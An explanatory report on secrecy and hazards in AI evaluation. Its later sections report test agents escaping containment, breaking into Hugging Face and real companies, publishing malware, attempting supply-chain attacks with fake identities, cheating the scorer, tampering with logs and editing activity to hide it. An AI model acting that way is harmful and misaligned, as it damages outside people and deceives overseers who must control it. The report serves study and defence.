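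These redactions matter more than those in the spring, when METR said that its conclusions didn't depend on anything hidden. Much of the evidence hidden in November had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since METR was investigating what makes Anthropic's research faster, which a competitor would want to know.

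A reviewer with access can correct a public account without publishing all the evidence. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

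### How METR keeps secrets

METR assigns information to six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and labels documents and message channels with their level. At the most restricted level, only the researchers testing an unreleased model know which company made it, what it can do and when the tests are taking place. They call the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Each evaluation has its own copy of the software, which only the people working on that evaluation can open. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations.

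The policy also covers less obvious leaks. A calendar entry may appear on the screen outside a meeting room. If an employee says that METR has no access to one model, it becomes easier to guess which models it can access. A forecast on a public prediction market can also reveal inside knowledge.

METR also limits what its staff can say about developers. They may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. But outside official communications, they should avoid saying that no company has a model close to completing some task. Listeners would take such a remark seriously because they know that METR sees unreleased models. The rule protects confidential information, but it also keeps some well-informed people out of public debate.

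These precautions did not prevent two security incidents in 2026, which METR (2026) described in August. In March a researcher who had no access to sensitive information was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the software controlling them, which was largely written by AI, silently turned off the login requirement. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the credential that lets a program use a company's models. Over three weeks the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits on public models.

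METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often produce heavy usage and strange errors. The developer had also provided the credits free, so spending had no natural limit, and METR could not set one on that key.

In May, attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database tool through its public viewer for test transcripts. A bug in the tool could have given outsiders access to unpublished results, including some sensitive model data that METR had put there by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the same tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

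METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident and treats both as near misses. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual spending. Each evaluator with access to an unreleased model is another place from which someone could steal that access, so developers have some reason to be selective about who gets it.

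### What secrecy costs

The most direct drawback is that other researchers can't repeat the work. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 account of the risks from automated AI research, it received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the account relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's own test suites for AI research. Outside researchers couldn't run those tests to check the results.

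Private evidence can also be less conclusive than outsiders assume. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results. METR's confidence rested partly on public evidence. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

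Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can find a mistake. If each qualified reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing a flaw in a test, one reviewer misses it 40% of the time, while five working independently all miss it only about 1% of the time. Real reviewers have similar training and tend to make similar mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller, but it could still be large. Qualified evaluators are already scarce, and confidentiality rules exclude most of them from any particular project.

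Secrecy also slows the work. Staff must set up separate software for each confidential evaluation, wait for companies to approve facts, and negotiate over wording. After learning of the attacks in May, METR turned off nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. Money spent on security staff and consultants could have paid for tests.

Some projects may never start because the team couldn't publish the results. Teams rarely announce the projects they abandon, so nobody knows how common this is. In the earlier worked example, the better test is worth 1.38 per model if the developer acts on 30% of positive results. If publication put enough pressure on the developer to raise that rate to 45%, the test would be worth 2.07. A test that costs 1.7 per model would then be worth building only if the team could publish the results. A right to publish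 at least the main finding, agreed before work begins, could make such a project worthwhile.

### The case for secrecy

Without confidentiality, evaluators could often test only publicly available models. No outsider could have tested the four companies' internal models in the spring of 2026 without the companies' agreement. If the realistic alternative to a redacted report is no report, the public is better off with the redacted one. Mowshowitz took this view of METR's November assessment, wanting fewer redactions but willing to accept them as a condition of the investigation.

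Secrecy can also reduce risk directly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response to METR's report from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

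McCandlish has a financial interest in keeping the details from competitors, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Anyone who thinks rapid AI progress is dangerous should hesitate to publish instructions for speeding it up. The argument is stronger for specific research methods than for a summary figure, such as the share of progress that comes from AI, since a competitor could do little with the number alone.

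People inside a company may also be more open if their words won't be made public. A researcher might tell METR that a safeguard doesn't work, but not if the remark could end up in a newspaper. But confidentiality also lets a company hide an embarrassing answer, so the reviewer needs the right to publish its own conclusion even when it can't quote the evidence.

Confidential evidence can still be useful later if someone preserves it. Developers that sign the European code of practice must keep detailed safety records for at least ten years and write detailed model reports that cover external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Investigators could then compare what a company knew before an accident with what it told the public.

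### Reporting without disclosing everything

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and document its metrics, data and procedure. UK AISI summarises the Canadian position as maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold only sensitive details such as hazardous datasets and ways around a model's safeguards. Several groups have tried to turn this idea into rules.

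*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for the chemical and biological benchmarks in developers' model reports. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard is a checklist of what outside readers need to know about a test, including what it measures, how the developer ran it and how the result influenced decisions. A developer can provide most of this without publishing the questions. For example, it can report how many attempts the model had and what score would have triggered safeguards.

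A reporting standard was clearly necessary. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared how much detail developers gave, and found that one reported scores alongside human and AI baselines while another said it had run expert-designed tests for weapons risks but gave no figures. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed and colleagues used the STREAM reporting standard to examine what developers included and omitted in three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argue that fuller reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests.

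Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for the reports of 2026, and individual examples vary. Reflection's account of its Beam trial showed how small the trial was, but OpenAI never disclosed the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. STREAM doesn't cover OpenAI's decision, because it concerned the model's behaviour rather than chemistry or biology, but readers needed the kind of information STREAM asks for to judge it.

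A second standard, AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. METR says its staff contributed to both AEF-1 and STREAM. SecureBio says it follows AEF-1, along with further principles of its own, in every model assessment, including its work on GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It also published a report on GPT-5.5 independently of OpenAI. Publishing that report is stronger evidence of independence than a promise to follow a standard, because a developer that controlled publication could have stopped it.

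Evaluators should report separately on each of AEF-1's three subjects. METR had unusually good access and reached its own conclusions in both of its big 2026 projects, so calling both simply "independent" would hide how much less transparent the second was.

The Frontier Model Forum's tiers for biological tests specify who should see each kind of information.

| Who should see it | Kind of information |
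|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general methods, participants' background, models tested, safe sample tasks, main results and limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and how the testers raised the model's performance |
| Only those who need it to act, such as the developer or a national security agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets |

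Information can move between tiers. If testers find a way to make a model give dangerous advice, they should tell the developer privately, but they can share it more widely once the developer has fixed the problem or after a set time, such as 12 months.

The forum's experts disagreed about whether testers should publish their elicitation methods, meaning how they had improved a model's performance. Many wanted this, but there was too little agreement to put it in the public tier. As a compromise, testers might publish the number of hours they spent or general techniques, such as giving the model tools. Readers could then spot a very weak effort but couldn't repeat the test.

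Some experts want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because other people need to check that claim. When a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is a reasonable way to protect dangerous details, but readers cannot tell whether a short report reflects a dangerous model or careless testing. An outside reviewer who has seen the full results can say which it is.

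Reports from 2026 follow some of the public tier's recommendations. OpenAI published a risk rating for GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities, and Reflection named the models in its trial. Hong and colleagues published their trial's tasks, conditions and success rates, although the forum's tiers recommend keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or fully private. This was easier to justify because their virus was harmless. Before publishing the details of a test closer to a real attack, the team would have to work out which ones would help an attacker, and the tiers leave most of that judgement to the evaluator.

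## When a test could help an attacker

Experts who write a dangerous-capability test first work out what an attacker would need to know. Their questions, notes and tools can therefore be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. Evaluators can reduce the hazard by changing the test or limiting who sees it, but this usually makes the results less accurate or harder to check.

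*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) covers attempts to trick models into unsafe answers. It recommends that evaluators deciding what to release consider whether the information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources an attacker would need to exploit it.

### What an attacker could take from a test

A test's questions and answers may teach an attacker something. For example, the answer to a question about why a dangerous procedure failed shows how to fix it. Test writers can ask about related but less dangerous knowledge instead, and have specialists screen every question. The test then measures the dangerous ability only indirectly, because a model that answers these questions correctly might still fail on the dangerous material.

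A test can also show which steps are hard, even if it doesn't explain how to carry them out. An attacker who learns that experts give most of the marks for one step knows which step to get help with. Reflection commissioned a marking scheme with 14 criteria for the trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus. The experts who wrote it left out several key criteria so that the scheme would not be hazardous. A plan could therefore score well and still fail in the laboratory.

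A developer can use a test with an automatic scorer to train a model. The model attempts each task many times, the scorer marks every attempt, and the developer trains the model to repeat whatever earned high marks. Anyone with an open-weight model and enough computing power could do this with a published hacking benchmark.

Some features of a good test make it a better training target. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of biology tasks for AI agents, recommends objective scoring, preferably by a program, and tasks that evaluators can run in large numbers. A training run needs both. *KaliBench* (2026), a benchmark for using security tools, has "verifiable rewards" in its title. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy invited guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous capabilities into optimisation targets. Evaluators can keep the tasks or the scorer private,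 but then outsiders can't rerun the test or find mistakes in the scoring.

The software that testers build to bring out a model's full ability may also help attackers, especially in hacking. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) studies how to get more out of agents that would otherwise give up on exploiting a software flaw, and acknowledges that its methods could serve attackers too. Its experiments used only publicly known flaws that already had patches, and the team did not release the attacks its agents produced. Evaluators can also keep their best agent software private and publish a simpler version, but anyone who uses the simpler version may underestimate the model.

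An uplift study trains its participants. Organisers can use a harmless stand-in, as Hong and colleagues did, though this makes the study less realistic. They can also vet the participants, but people who pass a background check may be less determined or more skilled than an attacker.

A trial on paper, like Reflection's, teaches participants less. Its 20 participants, none with a scientific education, had five hours to write a plan with a model's help, and 17 scored zero. They probably learned little that was dangerous, but a study on paper can't show whether anyone could carry out a plan.

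Finally, attackers can use a published result to choose a model. Reflection's report compares how often 13 open-weight models refused 398 high-risk biology requests. Three models refused more than 60% of them, and the other ten each refused at most 36%. Someone looking for a compliant model could start with that comparison, though they could also find one by trying a few models themselves.

Evaluators can delay such results or publish only a summary. The MLCommons benchmark suggests reporting totals, broad categories of attack and sanitised examples. But if a summary doesn't name the models, customers can't avoid the weak ones and developers feel less pressure to fix them.

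Delay can also mislead the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a laboratory uplift study whose results had to go to an independent board of biosafety and national security experts, whose review would determine whether and when they were published. If a board like this held back only alarming results, the published record would make AI look safer than it is.

### Two sets of biology questions

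The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is public, while SecureBio shares its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) only with certain groups.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued that private tests were holding back research on making models safer. They wanted a public benchmark for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. The version they describe has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, hacking and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

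To make publication safer, they wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of something more dangerous. They dropped every question a specialist flagged as sensitive. Two further specialists checked each biology and chemistry question, and the team took legal advice on American export controls.

The screening removed 122 biology questions, which the team kept as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the screening barely reduced the test's accuracy. However, both models were fairly small, and the similarity might not hold for a stronger model or a practical task.

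The public release gave other researchers a common way to compare unlearning methods. Li and colleagues' method cut one model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57%. But its score on ordinary virology questions dropped from 52.4% to 22.9%, so the method also removed knowledge that a doctor or vaccine researcher might want.

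WMDP was never very useful for assessing the strongest models. GPT-4 already scored 81.6% on the biology questions when Li and colleagues tested it, and WMDP, like other knowledge quizzes, can help rule out a danger but not establish one. Publication made high scores even harder to interpret, because a later model may have trained on the questions. Many questions also came from open-access papers that were probably already in models' training data.

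SecureBio made a different trade-off with the VCT. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Reviewers checked the questions, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322, of which 221 include an image. The test concentrates on methods that could be used in medicine or misused, but leaves out a small amount of material that SecureBio judged too hazardous. According to the Frontier Model Forum, which supported the test's development, safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on AI and biology can get the full set.

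Restricted sharing makes it less likely that models have trained on the questions, so a high score is better evidence of ability. Developers still adopted the test, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the VCT among the three benchmarks used most often in developers' biorisk evaluations. Epoch AI also notes that people can usually analyse a benchmark's example questions, whereas other kinds of evaluation often reveal too little for readers to interpret the result. Publishing a few examples can therefore preserve some of the benefit of openness.

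The main drawback of keeping test questions private is that fewer outside experts can check them. SecureBio found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. If those questions were public, more virologists could help decide whether the models or the answer key was wrong.

By 2026 the two tests had different uses. Unlearning researchers still use WMDP. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tests a new method on two small models, including the one whose biology score Li and colleagues had cut to 29.3%. But WMDP isn't among the biology tests in Reflection's November report, which relies heavily on SecureBio's tests.

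SecureBio's July 2026 revision of the VCT has 279 questions. Experts score 21.1% on the questions without images, while the best open-weight model in Reflection's comparison scores 56.4%. Developers can therefore no longer use the VCT to reassure themselves that their models fall short of experts, although they can still use it to compare models. SecureBio now posts model scores on a public dashboard and keeps several newer question sets private, according to its *2025 in Review*.

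Secrecy mainly kept the VCT's scores meaningful. The test still became easier for models because they improved at virology in general. Researchers still use WMDP because anyone can download it. A team therefore has more reason to restrict sharing if it wants to measure danger, and more reason to publish if it wants others to develop a safeguard.

### A hacking benchmark released in parts

Hacking tests offer another option, because software makers can fix the flaws that a test reveals. *MobileCybench* (2026) measures whether agents can find and exploit flaws in 13 open-source mobile apps. While building and running the test, the team found 23 flaws that nobody had reported before and told the apps' maintainers.

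The team released the testing software, the 13 app environments and 495 automated checks for flaws. It also released examples of five newly found flaws that were already public. It withheld the other examples until fixes are available, along with the agents' attacks and the records of their runs. People outside the team can run the benchmark on a new model but can't read the original records to see how an agent succeeded or whether it cheated.

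Other teams have made different choices. *HackWorld* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on web applications, argues that the benefits of public release outweigh the risks, partly because other researchers can verify and improve the work. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) publishes only anonymised outcomes and combined analyses, and withholds its private targets, the instructions for exploiting them, the patches and the full records. For *ExploitGym* (2026), researchers ran all experiments through OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes for approved security work. They plan to withhold details of any new flaw until a patch exists or the standard 90 days have passed.

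MobileCybench's approach seems the best of these for flaws that someone will fix soon, because the withheld material becomes much less dangerous once users install the patch. It would work badly for a procedure for making a pathogen, because no patch can make that procedure less dangerous.

### The argument against building a test

These risks support an argument that evaluators should not build some tests at all:

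1. A realistic test of a dangerous ability has to contain material that would help someone use that ability to cause harm.
2. Some of the material will reach people who would misuse it, because the evaluators publish it or fail to protect it.
3. As a result, severe harm becomes more likely than if nobody had built the test.
4. The test does too little good to make up for this, because developers may ignore the result or would have acted anyway.

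The claim about dangerous material is true of only some tests. SecureBio says all the techniques in the VCT are standard methods that researchers use every day for beneficial work. A test can leak even when evaluators intend to keep it private, as METR's accidental exposure of a database tool in 2026 showed.

An outside test may add little danger if developers would measure the capability anyway, but this is a weak defence of publishing it. Developers do run their own biorisk tests, but if a developer would have learned the same thing from its own test, the outside test also does less good. A published test is also more likely to reach an attacker than a private one inside a single company. The argument might still justify building a private outside test to check the developer's results.

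Another reply is that defenders need the result. SecureBio (2026) reports contracts to develop biological evaluations for the European Commission's AI Office and for CAISI in the United States, so governments evidently want such tests. Results can also support specific safeguards. After finding that models outperformed virologists on the VCT, SecureBio recommended that publicly available models not give expert guidance on the methods most likely to help someone cause mass harm. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* proposes that AI companies give such help only to researchers they have vetted. Officials and companies need to know how well models perform to decide on a safeguard like this, but most of them don't need the answer key. Unlearning researchers are an exception because they need questions and text to work with.

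Another defence of publication is that the content is already public. *CyberChainBench* (2026) makes this argument for its attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that control assets on a blockchain. All the attacks come from a public collection of past incidents, and the contracts have since been patched, abandoned or emptied. The defence is convincing in this case because an attacker gains little from a working attack on an empty contract.

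The argument that a benchmark is safe to release because its facts are public is less convincing for biology. Even if every fact is public, experts may have spent months selecting the useful ones, checking them and putting them in order. An attacker who obtains the benchmark can skip that work. Li and colleagues drew heavily on published papers but still removed 122 questions.

Curated material can also undo developers' precautions. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that some developers of biological AI models chose not to train on virology data, but that others may still be able to find the data on the web and use it. A well-organised collection of such data would make this easier.

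Some test content isn't public. Liu and colleagues report that one of the three tasks in ABC-Bench has no published protocol, and that the models they tested did worst on it. A detailed solution to such a task would give an attacker new information.

Evaluators can usually keep most of a test's benefit while withholding the dangerous parts, so the risk of helping an attacker is a stronger argument against publishing everything than against building the test. They have the most reason not to build a test if writing the answer key would require inventing a dangerous method, because they would be creating a hazard that would not otherwise exist.

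### Evidence that tests have caused harm

There is little evidence on whether published tests have increased dangerous capabilities or helped anyone misuse AI. Li and colleagues consulted outside biosecurity experts and judged that WMDP's biology content was unlikely to add significant risk, but they did not measure that risk. An attacker has no reason to say which benchmark was useful, and an investigator would struggle to separate a benchmark's influence from that of the papers it was based on.

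In one relevant experiment, Li and colleagues removed hacking knowledge from a small model, then trained it further on text they had collected for the project, and its score on WMDP's hacking questions recovered. This shows that unlearning gives little protection once people can train an open model further. The model had the knowledge before they removed it, so the experiment doesn't show that a benchmark gave a model a new ability.

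The paper is also inconsistent about which text the researchers used. According to the main account, they used their collection of ordinary computing text, but a caption gives the collection about hacking instead. If ordinary text was enough, withholding the hacking collection would not have prevented the recovery.

There is better evidence for the general claim that training a model on dangerous subjects makes it better at them. OpenAI raised gpt-oss's biology scores with extra training in its worst-case experiment. But OpenAI had a lot of computing power and its own training systems, so the experiment doesn't show how much an outsider could gain from a published benchmark.

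Evaluators could measure this risk before releasing a test. They could train one copy of a small model on the material they plan to publish and another on ordinary text from the same field, then test both on private questions. If the first copy did much better, they could remove the material responsible. The result might not apply to a larger model, but it would be better evidence than experts' opinions alone.

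### How expected harm can reverse a ranking

In this invented example, a team can either build a detailed biology test or study how well cheap quizzes predict laboratory results. Over their useful lives, the test has an expected benefit of 10 and the study 7. If neither does any harm, the test comes out ahead, 8 to 5, after subtracting 2 for the resources each project uses.

Suppose that publishing the whole test creates a 1% chance of helping someone carry out an attack that would otherwise have failed, and that the attack would cause a loss of 500. The expected harm is 5, so the test's value falls to 3 and the study becomes the better project.

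The team could instead share the test only with vetted researchers. Assume this removes four-fifths of the risk but lowers the benefit from 10 to 9, because fewer people can find mistakes.

| Project | Benefit | Cost | Expected harm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology test, published in full | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Biology test, restricted | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Study of cheap quizzes | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

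The restricted test is now the best choice. A team that compared only the published test with the study would have dropped the biology project too soon.

The 1% is a guess, so the break-even points matter more than the exact values. Full publication is best if its chance of enabling an attack is below 0.25%. The restricted test is best between 0.25% and 2%, and the study is best above 2%. The top of the middle range is eight times the bottom, so experts who disagree about the exact figure might still agree on restricted sharing.

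## When a test causes harm while it runs

Keeping a test private doesn't protect outsiders from the agents that take it. During several hacking tests in 2026, agents broke into the systems of real organisations, and in most cases the testers believed the agents were offline.

### Realism and containment

A hacking test is most informative when the agent has what a real attacker would have. Attackers can search the internet, download tools and open accounts. If they have stolen a model, they can also avoid the developer's cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Testers who want to know the worst an attacker could do therefore give the agent internet access and switch off the classifiers. Both choices remove a safeguard that might have stopped the agent from harming anyone outside the test.

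Containment means the technical limits that keep an agent inside the test environment. An agent on a sealed network can't attack anyone outside it, but it also can't look up a manual or download a missing tool. If it fails, the testers may not know whether it lacked the ability or only the tool.

ARC Evals avoided this conflict in its 2023 phishing test by keeping every email in-house, and the agents it tested were too weak to do much harm anyway. By 2026, agents could work on a hacking task for a day or more without help, and some could find flaws in the systems that contained them.

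### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face while taking a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had tried to keep them offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models with reduced safeguards exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

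*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, although each was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox (an isolated test environment). For the investigation, two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

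An early report in Fortune (2026), from late July, said the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would help them pass ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark they were attempting. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigators' report, the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

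The two accounts suggest different precautions. If the agents were only looking for answers, testers could keep the answers off the internet. If the agents were trying to fool the scorer, testers also need to put the scorer and the logs out of the agents' reach.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. CyberScoop (2026) reports that the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months before the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

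### Tests that were supposed to be offline

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that six runs were involved, or about one in 23,500.

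In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests and training and found no other cases as serious as these.

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same contractor, Irregular. Each agent had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target, an exercise known as capture-the-flag. The agents were told they had no internet access, but they did.

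- Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It made this mistake in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded users' data and deleted a user's account.
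- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. This may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off only about 5% of the time.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It then broke into an outsider's machine and read someone's personal information.

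An OpenAI model made much the same mistake as Opus 4.7 in Irregular's tests. According to OpenAI (2026), the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website's, and the model exploited a basic flaw in the site and used credentials it found. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment, but OpenAI did not name those developers. Checking the fictional names against real ones would have taken little effort and prevented some of this.

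### The 122 runs with the internet on

UK AISI, by contrast, gave its agents internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with an existing one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with the developers' classifiers off. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

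In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people use. It proposed the code to a public open-source project, then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

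Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and Sol did so in one of its 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI, Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

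### What went wrong

The testers' mistakes and the agents' behaviour both contributed to all these incidents.

| Test | Internet access | Testers' mistakes | What the agents did beyond the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | Closed, but the agents found a way through | Missed warning signs and left flaws in shared infrastructure | Coordinated with one another, tried to fool the scorer and broke into other systems |
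| Irregular's | Open by mistake | Told the agents they were offline and, in Anthropic's cases, set no limits on targets | Attacked real systems, in some cases despite strong signs that they were real |
| UK AISI's | Open on purpose | Gave no rules for using the internet, made errors in some task instructions and had no live monitoring built for the test | Tried to deceive people and plant malicious code |

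Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection in Irregular's environment to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. When a developer hires a contractor, each can assume the other has checked the containment. Trying to load a web page from inside the environment before the test would probably have revealed the problem.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because its models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. It now says it relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. In its later analysis, it attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

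The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic edited the evidence in the original transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, then reran the model from points in that transcript. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic reran a key moment unchanged, the model acted against the company 69% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system saying access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Clear instructions about permission would therefore be an easy precaution, at least for models like Opus 4.7.

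UK AISI had named some systems as out of scope, according to OpenAI, but hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. UK AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, but this doesn't fully explain what happened, since some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

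Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. That makes isolation the most urgent fix for a contractor. But the attack on Hugging Face began in an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate, so testers also need to plan for agents that get out.

Monitoring matters as much as isolation, and UK AISI monitored its tests better than the others did. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic three days after the behaviour began and stopped every run within about an hour. Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest incident. Before the company disclosed that case, the office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, complained in a letter that the incidents Anthropic had admitted by then had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. The office also saw nothing in Anthropic's response to suggest that the company's own systems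 would ever have caught them. One likely reason for the difference is that people who think a test is offline don't watch for internet traffic.

### What a simulation can show

In September UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra without putting real people at risk. The open-source maintainers in the test were simulated, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. UK AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models.

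Testers can repeat a simulation as often as their budget allows and reset it after every run, so agents can't leave anything behind for one another. They can also put different models in exactly the same situation. The live test in July was much less precise. Sol behaved in an unsanctioned way in one of 35 runs, so its true rate of such behaviour could plausibly have been anywhere from almost zero to about 15%, even if the runs had been independent.

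Astra looks safer than Sol in OpenAI's own simulation, which used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour (34 against Sol's 73, according to Socket), though it received more for searching for credentials. OpenAI's and UK AISI's findings can both be right, because OpenAI simulated everyday coding work, in which serious misbehaviour was rare for either model, while UK AISI looked at one kind of attack. OpenAI's result is more relevant to a buyer who wants a coding assistant, and UK AISI's to an evaluator about to give Astra a hacking task.

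Neither result shows what Astra would do to people it judged to be real. Anthropic had the same problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might have behaved better on the real internet, or they might have convinced themselves that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 appears to have done.

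A simulation also contains only the systems and people that its designers thought to include. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of realism with signs of simulation, so its pre-release tests did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. Simulated maintainers may also be easier or harder to fool than real ones. Simulations can therefore reveal a dangerous tendency, but a model that behaves safely in them may still have one.

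Testers can recover some of the lost realism without a live connection. Irregular has continued to test models for OpenAI, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tasks in which models attack current commercial software and hardware that have no deliberately planted flaws. A team can buy such products and attack its own copies. It could also let agents download approved tools but block them from posting or sending anything.

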